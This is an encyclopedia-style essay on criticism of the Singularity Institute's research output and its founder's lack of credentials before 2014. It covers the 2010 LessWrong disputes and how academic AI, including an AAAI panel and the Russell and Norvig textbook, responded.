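# Criticism of the Singularity Institute's research output and credentials before 2014

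## The institute, its people and what it had published by 2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It opened in 2000 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Its staff held that the arrival of such machines could determine humanity's future, for better or worse, and that hardly anyone else was preparing for it. Critics, including some who accepted most of that argument, doubted that the institute was equipped to do anything about it. Its founder was self-taught, its staff had published little peer-reviewed work, and academic AI researchers mostly ignored them. Supporters answered that degrees and journal publications are poor measures of how well someone can think about a new problem. The institute's record is fairly easy to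 establish, and much of the dispute was about what to infer from it.

These machines are examples of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. The "singularity" in the institute's old name is the point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence.

### From building an AI to making one safe

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institute on 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky, then twenty, had already written several long documents on how to design a superhuman AI, and the institute intended to build one. Until 2006, it stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

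In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" as a technical term for AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. He ruled out any way of making AI Friendly that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he expected that an AI might quickly improve far past the human level. The institute later also used "Friendly AI" to mean the theory of how to build such a system.

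According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute originally aimed to speed up AI and turned towards risk in 2005. Its tax forms suggest a more gradual change, since they included the word "Friendly" from the start. In 2007 the institute changed its stated purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and fostering a community of researchers. From 2010 it committed to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and, more broadly, to improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

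The institute had begun with a plan to build an AI, but it now described its work mainly as theory. It still held the older aim. In February 2011 staff told Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, and that the project could one day cost several million dollars a year. The shift towards theory makes papers more important in judging the institute's record, because theorists have little else to show, while a team building a machine can reasonably have few.

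### The staff around 2010

For most of its first decade the institute was very small. It held about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), a review of its tax filings by a reader of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The institute began receiving larger sums when the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in a fundraiser that closed in early 2006. In 2009 it took in $631,794 and lost $118,803 to theft. Karnofsky noted that by early 2011 it was spending around $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

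Four full-time employees received salaries: Yudkowsky ($80,000), the president Michael Vassar ($60,000), the chief operating officer Amy Willey ($50,000) and the researcher Anna Salamon ($36,000). Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, also researchers, got room and board and $1,500 a month. Besides doing research, the staff ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about a thousand people and roughly paid for itself.

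Yudkowsky had no high school or university degree. His colleagues had more conventional backgrounds. Carl Shulman had a BA in philosophy from Harvard, had attended law school at New York University and had worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, according to the Alignment Forum's *Carl Shulman*. A biographical note to an article by de Blanc lists a BS in mathematics from Temple University and a prize for excellence in the subject in 2006. Salamon and Shulman shared the job of getting the group's ideas into academic venues, and in 2009 Salamon gave an invited talk on long-term AI forecasting at a Santa Fe Institute conference. Rayhawk spent part of this period surveying the literature on AGI. Shulman's and de Blanc's degrees are good ones, but a bachelor's degree does not train someone to do research, and people usually enter academic AI through a doctorate.

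Several of the institute's newer authors came through its Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, described the first summer as fifteen LessWrong readers in a big house in Santa Clara, California, with whiteboards and a list of projects. Projects for the next intake ranged from research on decision theory to editing the LessWrong wiki, and included "Writing academic conference/journal papers to seed academic literatures" on the risks of AI. Salamon asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). A history of academic publication was one of many bonuses listed, along with extraversion and web design. Applicants sent a short email, and those accepted received room, board and, if necessary, airfare,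 but no stipend.

In the replies under the call, a software developer from Sweden said he had used his vacation to spend five weeks at the institute, where he worked on the Summit's website, an online forecasting tool and papers with Shulman and another young author, Nick Tarleton. An eighteen-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked what to study to be useful. Salamon recommended mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, because they teach useful habits of thought, and asked him to write to her.

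The fellows program was a cheap way to find motivated people, at about $15,000 a month in early 2011. It was probably a poor way to produce journal articles, because getting one through review commonly takes a year or more and most fellows stayed for weeks or months.

### What different venues check

In peer review, other specialists assess a paper before a journal, conference or edited book accepts it. The amount of checking varies widely, and academic fields disagree about which venues deserve credit.

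Mainstream AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, because the field moves too fast for most of them to wait for journals. They submit complete papers to meetings such as AAAI or NIPS (now NeurIPS), where several referees read each one. Around 2010 the organisers rejected roughly three in four. An accepted paper is the finished publication, and hiring committees treat it as one. Philosophers publish mainly in journals, and the leading philosophy journals reject more than nine submissions in ten. Philosophers mostly use conferences to try out arguments before sending them to a journal, so organisers can choose speakers from abstracts alone.

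The institute took its papers to meetings on computing and philosophy, which followed the custom in philosophy of asking for extended abstracts. The call for the seventh European Computing and Philosophy Conference, *ECAP 2008* (2008), asked for about 1,000 words. For the eighth, in Munich in October 2010, the host university invited papers from philosophy, computer science, robotics, engineering and the social sciences (TUM, *E-CAP10*). That meeting had a track on the singularity, which also took submissions by extended abstract. Shulman advertised it on LessWrong, offered to discuss drafts with anyone unsure of an idea, and said the institute might pay for travel. He wrote that good papers could help to "legitimate and cultivate the field", but that poor ones might do the opposite.

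The Asia-Pacific conference in the same subject printed very short papers. The three-page *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) argues that "judge actions by their consequences" is not yet an instruction one could give a machine, because consequentialists disagree about many of the details. It lists points on which their intuitions conflict and concludes that machine ethics will need help from moral psychology. Three pages is enough space to outline that case but hardly enough to defend it.

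A referee who sees only a 1,000-word abstract can tell whether the topic fits and the claim makes sense, but cannot check the argument step by step. AI researchers would therefore give such a paper little weight, and philosophers would tend to wait for the journal version.

In an edited book, the editors usually invite the authors and read the chapters themselves, and a university press will normally show the plan or the manuscript to outside readers, so a chapter's standing depends heavily on who the editors are. Moderators of arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, check little more than whether a paper is on topic. Technical reports and working papers appear on the website of the author's own institution. University laboratories issue them too, generally as early versions of work they will submit elsewhere.

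### Twenty items in ten years

MIRI's own list of its publications has twenty entries for the years 2001 to 2010. Sorted by venue, they come out as follows.

| Venue | 2001–2008 | 2009–2010 | Usual check before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's own website | 2 | 5 | None from outside |
| arXiv | 0 | 1 | Moderators, for topic |
| Edited books | 3 | 0 | Editors, sometimes outside readers |
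| Computing and philosophy conferences | 0 | 9 | Organisers and referees, mostly on an extended abstract |
| Selective AI conferences | 0 | 0 | Several referees, on the full paper |
| Journals | 0 | 0 | Referees, often over several rounds |

The critics' case rests mainly on the last two rows, and for these years the critics are correct. The first journal articles in the list date from 2012. The columns complicate this slightly, because Yudkowsky was the sole author of all five items up to 2008, so for most of the decade people who criticized the institute's output were criticizing his work alone.

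Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* runs to more than 270 pages, including a glossary and a list of frequently asked questions. The institute put it on its website in June 2001, after circulating earlier drafts, and asked academics and futurists for comments. Two well-known sympathisers, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, supplied praise that was printed in the opening pages. Their praise is some evidence that informed people found the work interesting, but it does not replace review by a referee, who can hold a paper back until the author fixes it. The institute also published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, directly on its website.

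The edited books were the most formal outlets of the decade. Yudkowsky announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his account of how a mind is put together, in April 2002. It was not published until 2007, in a Springer volume co-edited by Goertzel, who became the institute's director of research that same year and so was not a very independent judge. Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) are more significant. Oxford University Press published the book, which was edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. One chapter surveys the psychological biases that distort people's judgement of large risks, and the other argues that AI could be both enormously dangerous and enormously helpful. Yudkowsky had written both by the end of 2005. They show that he could satisfy serious editors, though the editors were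 not AI researchers.

Publication sped up in 2009, with nine conference papers within two years. Their topics included arms control between countries racing towards AI, the economics of minds that run as software, and whether a superintelligent machine would be benevolent by default. Shulman wrote or co-wrote five of the nine and Salamon three. Yudkowsky wrote none, so his lack of a degree has no direct bearing on these papers, which make up almost half of the list.

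The entry closest to ordinary technical work is a short mathematical paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009). It considers an agent that is uncertain about its environment and weighs a space of hypotheses that includes every computable function. The agent aims to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probability. De Blanc proved that, under certain assumptions, this average does not exist if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. The payoffs can grow faster than the probabilities of stranger hypotheses shrink, so the sum never settles on a value. He gave Temple's mathematics department as his address and added that he had written the paper in association with the institute. The paper was posted to arXiv without peer review, which matters less for a proof than for most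 work because any competent reader can check it.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is harder to excuse on those grounds. It sets out Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice for situations in which others can predict what the agent will decide. Philosophers had been publishing on that problem in books and journals since 1969, so suitable referees existed, but the institute published the paper only on its own website.

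In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Vassar's team named six "foundational publications", among them the works of 2001 and 2004, de Blanc's proof and *Timeless Decision Theory*. Only one of the six, the Oxford chapter on AI, had gone through an outside publisher, and the list included none of the conference papers. The staff did not believe that their most important ideas were the ones that had been peer reviewed.

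MIRI's list also leaves out the Sequences, which were probably the most widely read work by anyone at the institute. They are several hundred blog essays on reasoning, science and AI that Yudkowsky published mostly between 2006 and April 2009, first on *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and then on LessWrong. No editor or referee approved them in advance, but readers argued with them in the comments, sometimes at great length. Yudkowsky had wanted since at least 2003 to write a book on rationality, partly to attract the exceptional programmers he thought the project needed, and in early 2011 he was turning the Sequences into two books. Under that plan, the essays were as much a recruiting tool as a research output, and they seem to have attracted recruits, since many of the Visiting Fellows first came across the institute through LessWrong.

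### Projects the institute dropped

Some of the institute's work that decade produced little that lasted. Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000 and marked large parts of it obsolete that September. In July 2001 the institute announced Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and put Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of developing it. It cancelled Flare in 2003. Staff later told Karnofsky that the language might have become popular and impressed people, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. The institute had also warned candidates, on a recruiting page from around 2002, that the team would probably write its AI in Java. When LessWrong readers made fun of this in the discussion under Salamon's call, Yudkowsky explained the old reasoning and added that he no longer saw AI as a coding problem.

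The institute returned to software once more in 2008, when it helped to found OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI that Goertzel directed. Eleven interns worked on the code that summer with money from Google. Interest faded after a change of leadership in 2009, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010. An outsider who wanted to judge the institute by what it had built, because it had so few refereed papers, would have found no finished system, though dropping a project after a change of mind can be sensible.

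## The 2010 dispute over a self-taught founder

In August 2010, multifoliaterose, a LessWrong user and graduate student in pure mathematics, began a series of posts arguing that donors should withhold money from the institute. He shared its concern about existential risk and thought governments and universities were neglecting the subject. He wanted more clever people to work on it, but complained that Yudkowsky put them off.

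*Existential Risk and Public Relations* quoted a video in which Yudkowsky described what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Vassar would take responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety, and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have to recognise another Eliezer Yudkowsky who could take over the project, if one showed up. Yudkowsky added that "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that".

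Multifoliaterose thought listeners would take Yudkowsky's statements as a claim that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. In that post he argued only that listeners had no way to check the claim, not that it was false. He reasoned that people who find a claim incredible think less of the speaker and then, half-consciously, of the causes the speaker supports. They react more strongly if they suspect the speaker is after status, and their friends may then avoid the subject too, for fear of looking like followers. On this reasoning, Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by making such statements, and a donation to the institute probably did more harm than good. Multifoliaterose advised donors to withhold money until the staff took more care over what they said.

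The critic relied mostly on his own acquaintances, saying that most of the smart people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Other commenters said they knew people who read Yudkowsky's writings on AI as entertainment. One commenter quoted recent remarks by academics who worried about existential risk, including a description of Yudkowsky as a high school dropout "who has never written a single computer program". Yudkowsky replied that this was "utterly false", since he had written his first program at five or six, in BASIC, on a home computer with 4K of memory. Writing a program as a child did not make him an expert on AI, but some of the contempt evidently rested on rumour, which he could not have dispelled by toning down his claims.

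Another commenter, by contrast, had become interested in the subject only because Yudkowsky's essays were so clear. These anecdotes are weak evidence, because people whom Yudkowsky had repelled would rarely be on LessWrong to say so, while many of his admirers were there. Multifoliaterose reported that Shulman saw some harm but thought the institute's overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive, though nobody had measured that effect.

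As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar held that anyone whom such remarks dissuaded was too irrational to be useful anyway. A comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's own was milder, saying that he would rather have a few really good allies than a lot of mediocre ones, and cared mainly about the top 5% of readers. This answer seems weak to me, because the people put off included talented mathematicians, and a busy person who has heard one outlandish remark may reasonably read no further. Other commenters made a better defence by appealing to honesty. If a donor asks Yudkowsky whether the institute's work matters more than almost anything else, and he believes it does, he can only say so or evade the question, and listeners notice evasion. Multifoliaterose replied that he would not object to the claim if the institute provided compelling evidence for it.

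### May anyone believe they are saving the world?

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), multifoliaterose moved from the effect of Yudkowsky's claims to whether Yudkowsky should believe them. He argued that the modern world is so complicated that nobody, however talented, can have good reason to think themselves the most important person in history without first doing something that "very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". Anyone who thinks so anyway, he said, has "extreme delusions of grandeur". He wrote with some sympathy, since he had spent part of high school believing that God had sent him to save the human race.

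The evidence that Yudkowsky held such a belief was thin. A commenter, JRMayne, had attributed it to him, and he had not denied it when multifoliaterose asked him to. One reader compared this to expecting Barack Obama to prove he is not a Muslim whenever someone asserts that he is. Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow, pointed to an old essay in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities, and multifoliaterose added a note to his post saying that this significantly lowered his confidence. Airedale also thought the meteorite remark could mean that Yudkowsky was hard to replace without being a unique genius. A replacement would need both rare ability and the wish to spend a lifetime on the problem, and hardly anyone had that wish.

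Yudkowsky answered with a *reductio ad absurdum*, arguing that the principle must be wrong because it led to an absurd conclusion. He believed that Friendly AI required a "reflective decision theory", a theory of choice that can handle an agent modifying itself, and that practically nobody was working on one. If both beliefs were true, the few people who did work on one would be extremely important, but under the principle they could not think so. They would therefore have to conclude that reflective decision theory cannot be known to be critical, which is a conclusion about AI based purely on an argument about their own psychology. He wrote that to find out what Friendly AI requires, "you have to reason about Friendly AI". He said he tried not to think about how important or unimportant the work made him.

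This defeats the principle as an absolute rule, but a commenter named khafra pointed out that it can be restated as a matter of probability. People who believe they are among the most important in the world, with nothing visible to show for it, are nearly always wrong. Belonging to that group should lower the odds that Yudkowsky is right, though other evidence may raise them again. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 such people is right, and that a reader finds Yudkowsky's arguments 100 times likelier to come from someone who is right than from someone who is not. The reader should then put the chance that he is right at about one in 100, which is far too low for confidence but high enough to justify a closer look. Multifoliaterose endorsed khafra's version and complained that Yudkowsky never addressed it.

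Another reader raised a different objection, which was that other people may take up a critical and neglected problem when it becomes more urgent. Someone who starts early has done something valuable, but the world does not necessarily depend on them.

The most useful comment in the thread came from someone working on the same problem. He split the claim that a person's work is very important into several parts, including that the world is in danger, that Friendly AI is possible and would help, and that the person's work contributes to it. Only the last part is about the person. If the others are true, even a small contribution matters a great deal, so someone can believe their work is very important without overrating their talents. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident about his technical contribution, though less than multifoliaterose supposed.

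### One in a billion

Multifoliaterose also put the probability of Yudkowsky "succeeding in playing a critical role" on his Friendly AI project at less than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wished the laws of argument allowed him to declare that his opponent had blown himself up. He also asked, "out of weary curiosity," what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't.

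One reader tested the one-in-a-billion estimate by breaking it into two parts. He thought there was an 80% chance that somebody would create AGI in the not-too-distant future, but was willing to accept any figure down to 1%. He then assumed that the project would have ten critical roles, filled at random from the people qualified for them. Even at 1%, the estimate would require 100 million people as well qualified as Yudkowsky. Only about 3.3 million people worked in computing and mathematics (apparently a US figure), and perhaps one in a hundred of those had heard of Friendly AI. If only that hundredth were qualified, the chance would be about three in a million, roughly 3,000 times the original estimate.

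Multifoliaterose objected that drawing names at random is a bad model because mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, and he doubted that the institute's staff were near the top. He also objected that the calculation assumed the first AGI would be a Friendly one. Both points are fair, and both lower the estimate. But his figure of one in a billion was more overconfident than the claim he was criticising for overconfidence, because it left almost no room for his model to be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that someone who is 90% sure of a model that gives one in a billion, and gives a 10% chance to a model that gives one in 10,000, should settle on roughly one in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from the second model.

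The estimate also seemed to conflict with his agreement that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99% of the population. He left readers to work out for themselves how both views could be true. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than most people's jobs, and a large community may achieve what no member could alone.

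Yudkowsky gave no estimate of success in the exchange. "Success is not assured," he wrote, and he denied being the protagonist of anything, on the grounds that the world is not a story. When someone asked him about three statements concerning a hypothetical world-saver, he said that he certainly did not give all three together a probability as high as 70%. That answer ruled out little besides certainty, and neither man gave donors much help in deciding between 70% and one in a billion.

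In October, multifoliaterose listed eight mistakes he had made in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had started the series during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to respond, and had made personal criticisms without trying other approaches first. Long conversations with Shulman had since shown him that he had misunderstood some of the institute's policies and had not known about some of its useful activities. He also said his estimate had covered only an attempt by Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer people to build a rapidly self-improving Friendly AI by themselves. It left out Yudkowsky's advocacy, which he thought might be very valuable. The narrower claim is much easier to believe, even if the number is still extreme. He did not withdraw his general doubts about the institute's approach.

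### What a missing degree tells an outsider

Many readers could not assess Yudkowsky's ideas, though much of the argument so far assumes they could. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), which multifoliaterose published between the two posts above, quotes a user called XiXiDu, who could not judge how likely a dangerous superhuman AI was and did not know whether to trust the data behind other people's estimates. Elsewhere XiXiDu asked what a politician or a billionaire should do if hundreds of AI experts said there was no risk and a small institute said there was. Someone advised him to "level up first", meaning he should learn enough to judge for himself. That is good advice for a student with several free years, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide on a grant next month.

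The argument from credentials is meant for people in this position. Its premise is that people with no formal training and few refereed papers who say they are solving a great technical problem are usually mistaken. Yudkowsky had no degree and had published little peer-reviewed work, so an outsider with no other evidence should expect him to be mistaken too.

I think this inference is sound, provided it stays a matter of probability. A doctorate in a technical subject means that several people who understood the subject read a long piece of work and could have failed it. A refereed paper means something similar on a smaller scale. These signals let an outsider rely on the judgement of specialists. Without them, the outsider has to rely on impressions, and plenty of cranks write well. Even an extremely clever self-taught person can spend ten years on an error that a supervisor would have caught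 in the first month.

A lack of academic recognition is weaker evidence against work that was never submitted than against work that referees rejected. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying roughly that academia had not rejected his ideas, since he had not done the work of getting its attention. That is a fair reply in the short run, but the institute was ten years old by 2010, and a long refusal to submit work for review is some evidence of how one expects it to be received.

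Credentials also mislead when they certify the wrong skill. No university offered a doctorate in Friendly AI. The commenter who had separated the claims thought useful work on it was very unlike most AI research and closer to pure mathematics, though nobody had yet stated the problems. If so, a machine learning professor's opinion of the technical programme deserved less weight than it appeared to. The professor would still know much more than Yudkowsky about how AI systems behave. Another commenter, who was not persuaded by the institute, argued that anyone predicting what future AI would do needed some grounding in present AI.

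Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard example of genius without credentials. He worked largely alone, and lost his college scholarship in India because he neglected every subject except mathematics. In January 1913 he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, enclosing about 120 results. Hardy went through them with his colleague J. E. Littlewood, concluded that Ramanujan was a mathematician of the highest class, and arranged for him to come to England. Two other eminent mathematicians had already ignored Ramanujan's letters, so the case shows that experts who filter by credentials can miss someone extraordinary.

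Ramanujan's example gives less support to someone who wants to skip expert review. He sought out experts and sent them specific statements they could test, and he had already published in an Indian mathematical journal. People also remember him because he turned out to be right, and have forgotten the many other amateurs whose letters mathematicians threw away. De Blanc's proof was the institute's closest equivalent to Ramanujan's letter. Readers could find most of Yudkowsky's work convincing or unconvincing, but could seldom show it to be correct.

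How much evidence a very ambitious claim needs depends on which part of it is in question. One commenter remarked that if Yudkowsky were trying to stop asteroids, he could say he was trying to save the world and nobody would look at him askance, because asteroids have caused mass extinctions before. The case for Friendly AI rested on a chain of more disputed premises. Yudkowsky's schooling has no bearing on whether those premises, which are about machines, are true, so a reader can take the danger seriously without trusting him much. A donor also needs to believe that this particular group can make progress, and a thin record matters a good deal to that judgment. The claim that nobody else could do the job needs the most evidence, since it requires a comparison with people who have never tried.

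Yudkowsky's defenders used the same kind of shortcut when it suited them. XiXiDu pointed out that Goertzel had read the institute's publications and the Sequences and remained unconvinced. A commenter answered that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his disagreement was not strong evidence. That may well be reasonable, but it meant judging Goertzel's views on AI by something other than his arguments about AI. Yudkowsky had objected when multifoliaterose did the same to him.

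### The papers and the link with Oxford

One commenter worried about the institute's insularity and had no interest in diagnosing Yudkowsky. She could see no public connection between the institute and universities, government agencies or companies with relevant expertise. She thought nobody was testing its ideas hard enough, because scientists had not evaluated them in the usual way. She added that anyone claiming to be saving the world would eventually need to produce more than speculative essays.

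Another reader called this factually inaccurate. He pointed out that LessWrong was a joint project of the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, and that the Summit's website listed Google and *Scientific American* among its partners. He also linked to academic papers that the institute's researchers had published.

A third commenter looked at the papers and said they were research or technical reports, not what academics call publications. To count as publications, the commenter said, they would have to appear in a reputable journal, which would give them some unbiased review, a place for critics to respond, a permanent home and an entry in the citation indexes. A respondent named several philosophy journals that might take such work and said the institute's staff were preparing to submit their current papers. The original critic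 conceded that she had exaggerated, though she still thought there was not much contact with academia.

Calling the institute's work "technical reports" was accurate for some of the most important work, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, but too harsh for the conference papers and book chapters, though none of the institute's work had yet appeared in a journal.

The Oxford link counts for more than a list of partners, but it is still limited as evidence. Running a website together does not involve checking anyone's research, and a company can lend its name to a conference without endorsing the host's theories. Bostrom's invitation to Yudkowsky to write two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* is better evidence. As one reader argued, anyone who respects Bostrom's judgement should therefore think somewhat better of Yudkowsky. This argument also relies on credentials, using Bostrom's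 standing in place of a degree. It supports the view that Yudkowsky was worth reading on the dangers of AI, but it is weak evidence that he could solve the mathematical problems he had set himself.

When somebody asked why the founder had not tried harder to win academic attention, the answer was that he had limited time and more important objectives. Another commenter suggested that a more practical test than anyone's schooling was whether the institute completed the specific projects it had recently raised money for, which included a number of academic papers. If those papers failed to appear, donors would have strong evidence against the institute's effectiveness.

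### The objection after 2010

In February 2014 multifoliaterose added notes to his old posts. He now thought he had based *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that his concerns had been legitimate but less significant than they had seemed. He wrote that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI because it had changed so much.

Yudkowsky continued to defend self-taught outsiders in a 2017 book. He argued that people should discuss an idea on its merits before they psychoanalyse whoever holds it, and that someone without formal expertise can sometimes be justifiably confident that the experts are wrong. One of his examples was his own view of Japanese monetary policy, which he had formed by reading economics blogs. Some critics responded unfavourably to this. Picking the right side in a dispute between economists is also easier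 than founding a new technical field.

By 2022, Yudkowsky had been making predictions in public for two decades, so people could judge him by his track record instead of his education. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, used his past forecasts to assess how much weight other people should give his views on the danger of AI. It acknowledged obvious reasons to give them a lot. After a long discussion, its writer said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A track record is a fairer test than a diploma because anyone can build one, but people can easily disagree about which forecasts to count.

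The question became more pressing in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think everyone would die if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods. Outsiders had much more help judging the danger than in 2010, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose credentials in AI nobody disputes, had signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Readers therefore no longer had to trust a self-taught writer to believe that the danger was worth taking seriously. But the statement did not say that extinction was nearly certain, so readers still had to judge the book's arguments for that much stronger claim themselves.

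## How much notice academic AI took, 2009 to 2012

A few hours after he became the institute's executive director in November 2011, Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to send him questions. A user called quartz asked how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". According to quartz, essentially no academics believed that anyone there was doing high-quality research. Quartz said this would hinder Muehlhauser's plan to find recruits through professors, and probably also meant that little high-quality research was going on.

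Quartz based the second point on Yudkowsky's remark at that year's Singularity Summit that most of what you need to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI, not anything specific to friendliness. If that is right, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work by the institute, because it would be about their own subject. Quartz saw no sign that they did, and thought the institute's publications, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, were mostly high-level arguments that gave them little to recognise. Unlike the complaints about Yudkowsky's schooling, this criticism does not depend on the researchers' credentials.

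### What the institute's side answered

James Miller, an economist who was writing a book on the singularity, replied that he thought extremely highly of Yudkowsky's writings and used some of them in his game theory classes. Shulman gave a longer list. He said that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that nobody had explained it properly to academic decision theorists. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue, had named *Creating Friendly AI* in his dissertation as one of three inspirations, alongside books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Nick Beckstead, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, said he had benefited greatly from talking to the staff. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had also found the institute's work helpful.

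The list refutes the literal claim of "essentially no academics". It is much weaker evidence against the charge about AI researchers, because nearly everyone on it was a philosopher or an economist. Shulman himself called these people a minority and said the institute was not well integrated with academia and had no PhDs on its staff.

Shulman blamed recruitment and secrecy. Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the technical work, with some help from Herreshoff, but for several years he had mostly been busy with his blogs and his book. He was also reluctant to release anything he thought would help people build AGI. Shulman said that talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing more interest, and some had started doctorates in AI, but the institute had no real research team for them to join.

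In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser first took quartz's question to be about journals, and explained why the institute did not try harder to publish in them. Quartz replied that the goal was to own, in fifteen years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI comparable in quality to Judea Pearl's *Causality*. Muehlhauser liked the idea, as long as the book did not teach anyone to build a dangerous AI. He estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written". He said the thinking was done, but he lacked people to write it up.

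That estimate is hard to fully believe. People usually find the gaps in a technical argument when they write it down, so an idea for a paper may fail once someone works it out in full. Even if all 40 papers were sound, AI researchers could hardly be blamed for not appreciating them before they were written.

Another of Muehlhauser's answers suggests that much of the thinking, including defining the problems precisely, was still to come. XiXiDu had asked what the institute would give a mathematician as good as Terence Tao to work on, and Muehlhauser listed several open problems. How can an agent make optimal decisions if it can edit its own source code, including the part that makes decisions? How can an AI keep the same goals when its picture of what the world is made of changes? How can designers give it preferences about the outside world instead of about a reward signal? These are good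 questions, and a computer scientist can see roughly what an answer would look like. But Muehlhauser added that the institute had yet to explain them in full technical detail, for lack of researchers and money.

A dissatisfied reader named bryjnar asked where the institute's progress was if it was solving the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. In bryjnar's view, the draft on timeless decision theory was at least evidence of work, and submitting it to a journal would make it more rigorous. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, replied that he "couldn't agree more" that the institute would seem to lack rigour until it published. He named several papers in preparation and admitted that only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, could amount to significant research progress. He said he was starting with the basics because nobody had yet summarised even those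 clearly.

XiXiDu predicted that readers would never see much more, because the institute would judge most real progress too dangerous to release. Bryjnar pointed out that the institute needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers, and that it would be withholding the only evidence that could persuade them. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to publish. Secrecy may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether the institute had secret results or no results at all.

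### The AAAI panel and the textbook

By then, AI researchers had looked at the institute's subject without its help. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who was president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. About two dozen well-known researchers, none from the institute, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. One group considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines.

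The panel's interim report, published that August, recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and about any large-scale loss of control. But the members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to avoid surprises. Leading researchers had therefore spent some time on the question and mostly rejected the institute's answer.

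The short report gave little of the panel's reasoning, so it is hard to judge how much weight the panel's rejection deserves. Rayhawk, the institute's researcher, asked what kind of machine the panel members had been imagining. Someone who spends their career on programs that learn one narrow task may never have considered a system that could plan how to build its own successor. His question was fair, but it didn't show that the panel was wrong.

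The best evidence of recognition is in the field's standard introductory textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Near the end, in a discussion of the risks of AI, the third edition (December 2009) describes Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI and cites his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Russell and Norvig report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will learn and change. They describe the challenge as one of mechanism design, which means setting up rules and incentives so that a system gives good results whatever its parts do. Designers would need checks and balances for AI systems as they evolve, and goals that stay friendly as the systems change.

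Russell and Norvig were experts in AI and could easily have left Yudkowsky out of their textbook. Instead, they treated his problem as a real one and presented it to students all over the world. Norvig knew something of the institute from speaking at the 2007 Summit, but that hardly explains the inclusion. However, the passage takes up only a few paragraphs in a book of more than a thousand pages, and it credits Yudkowsky with describing a problem but reports no result of his.

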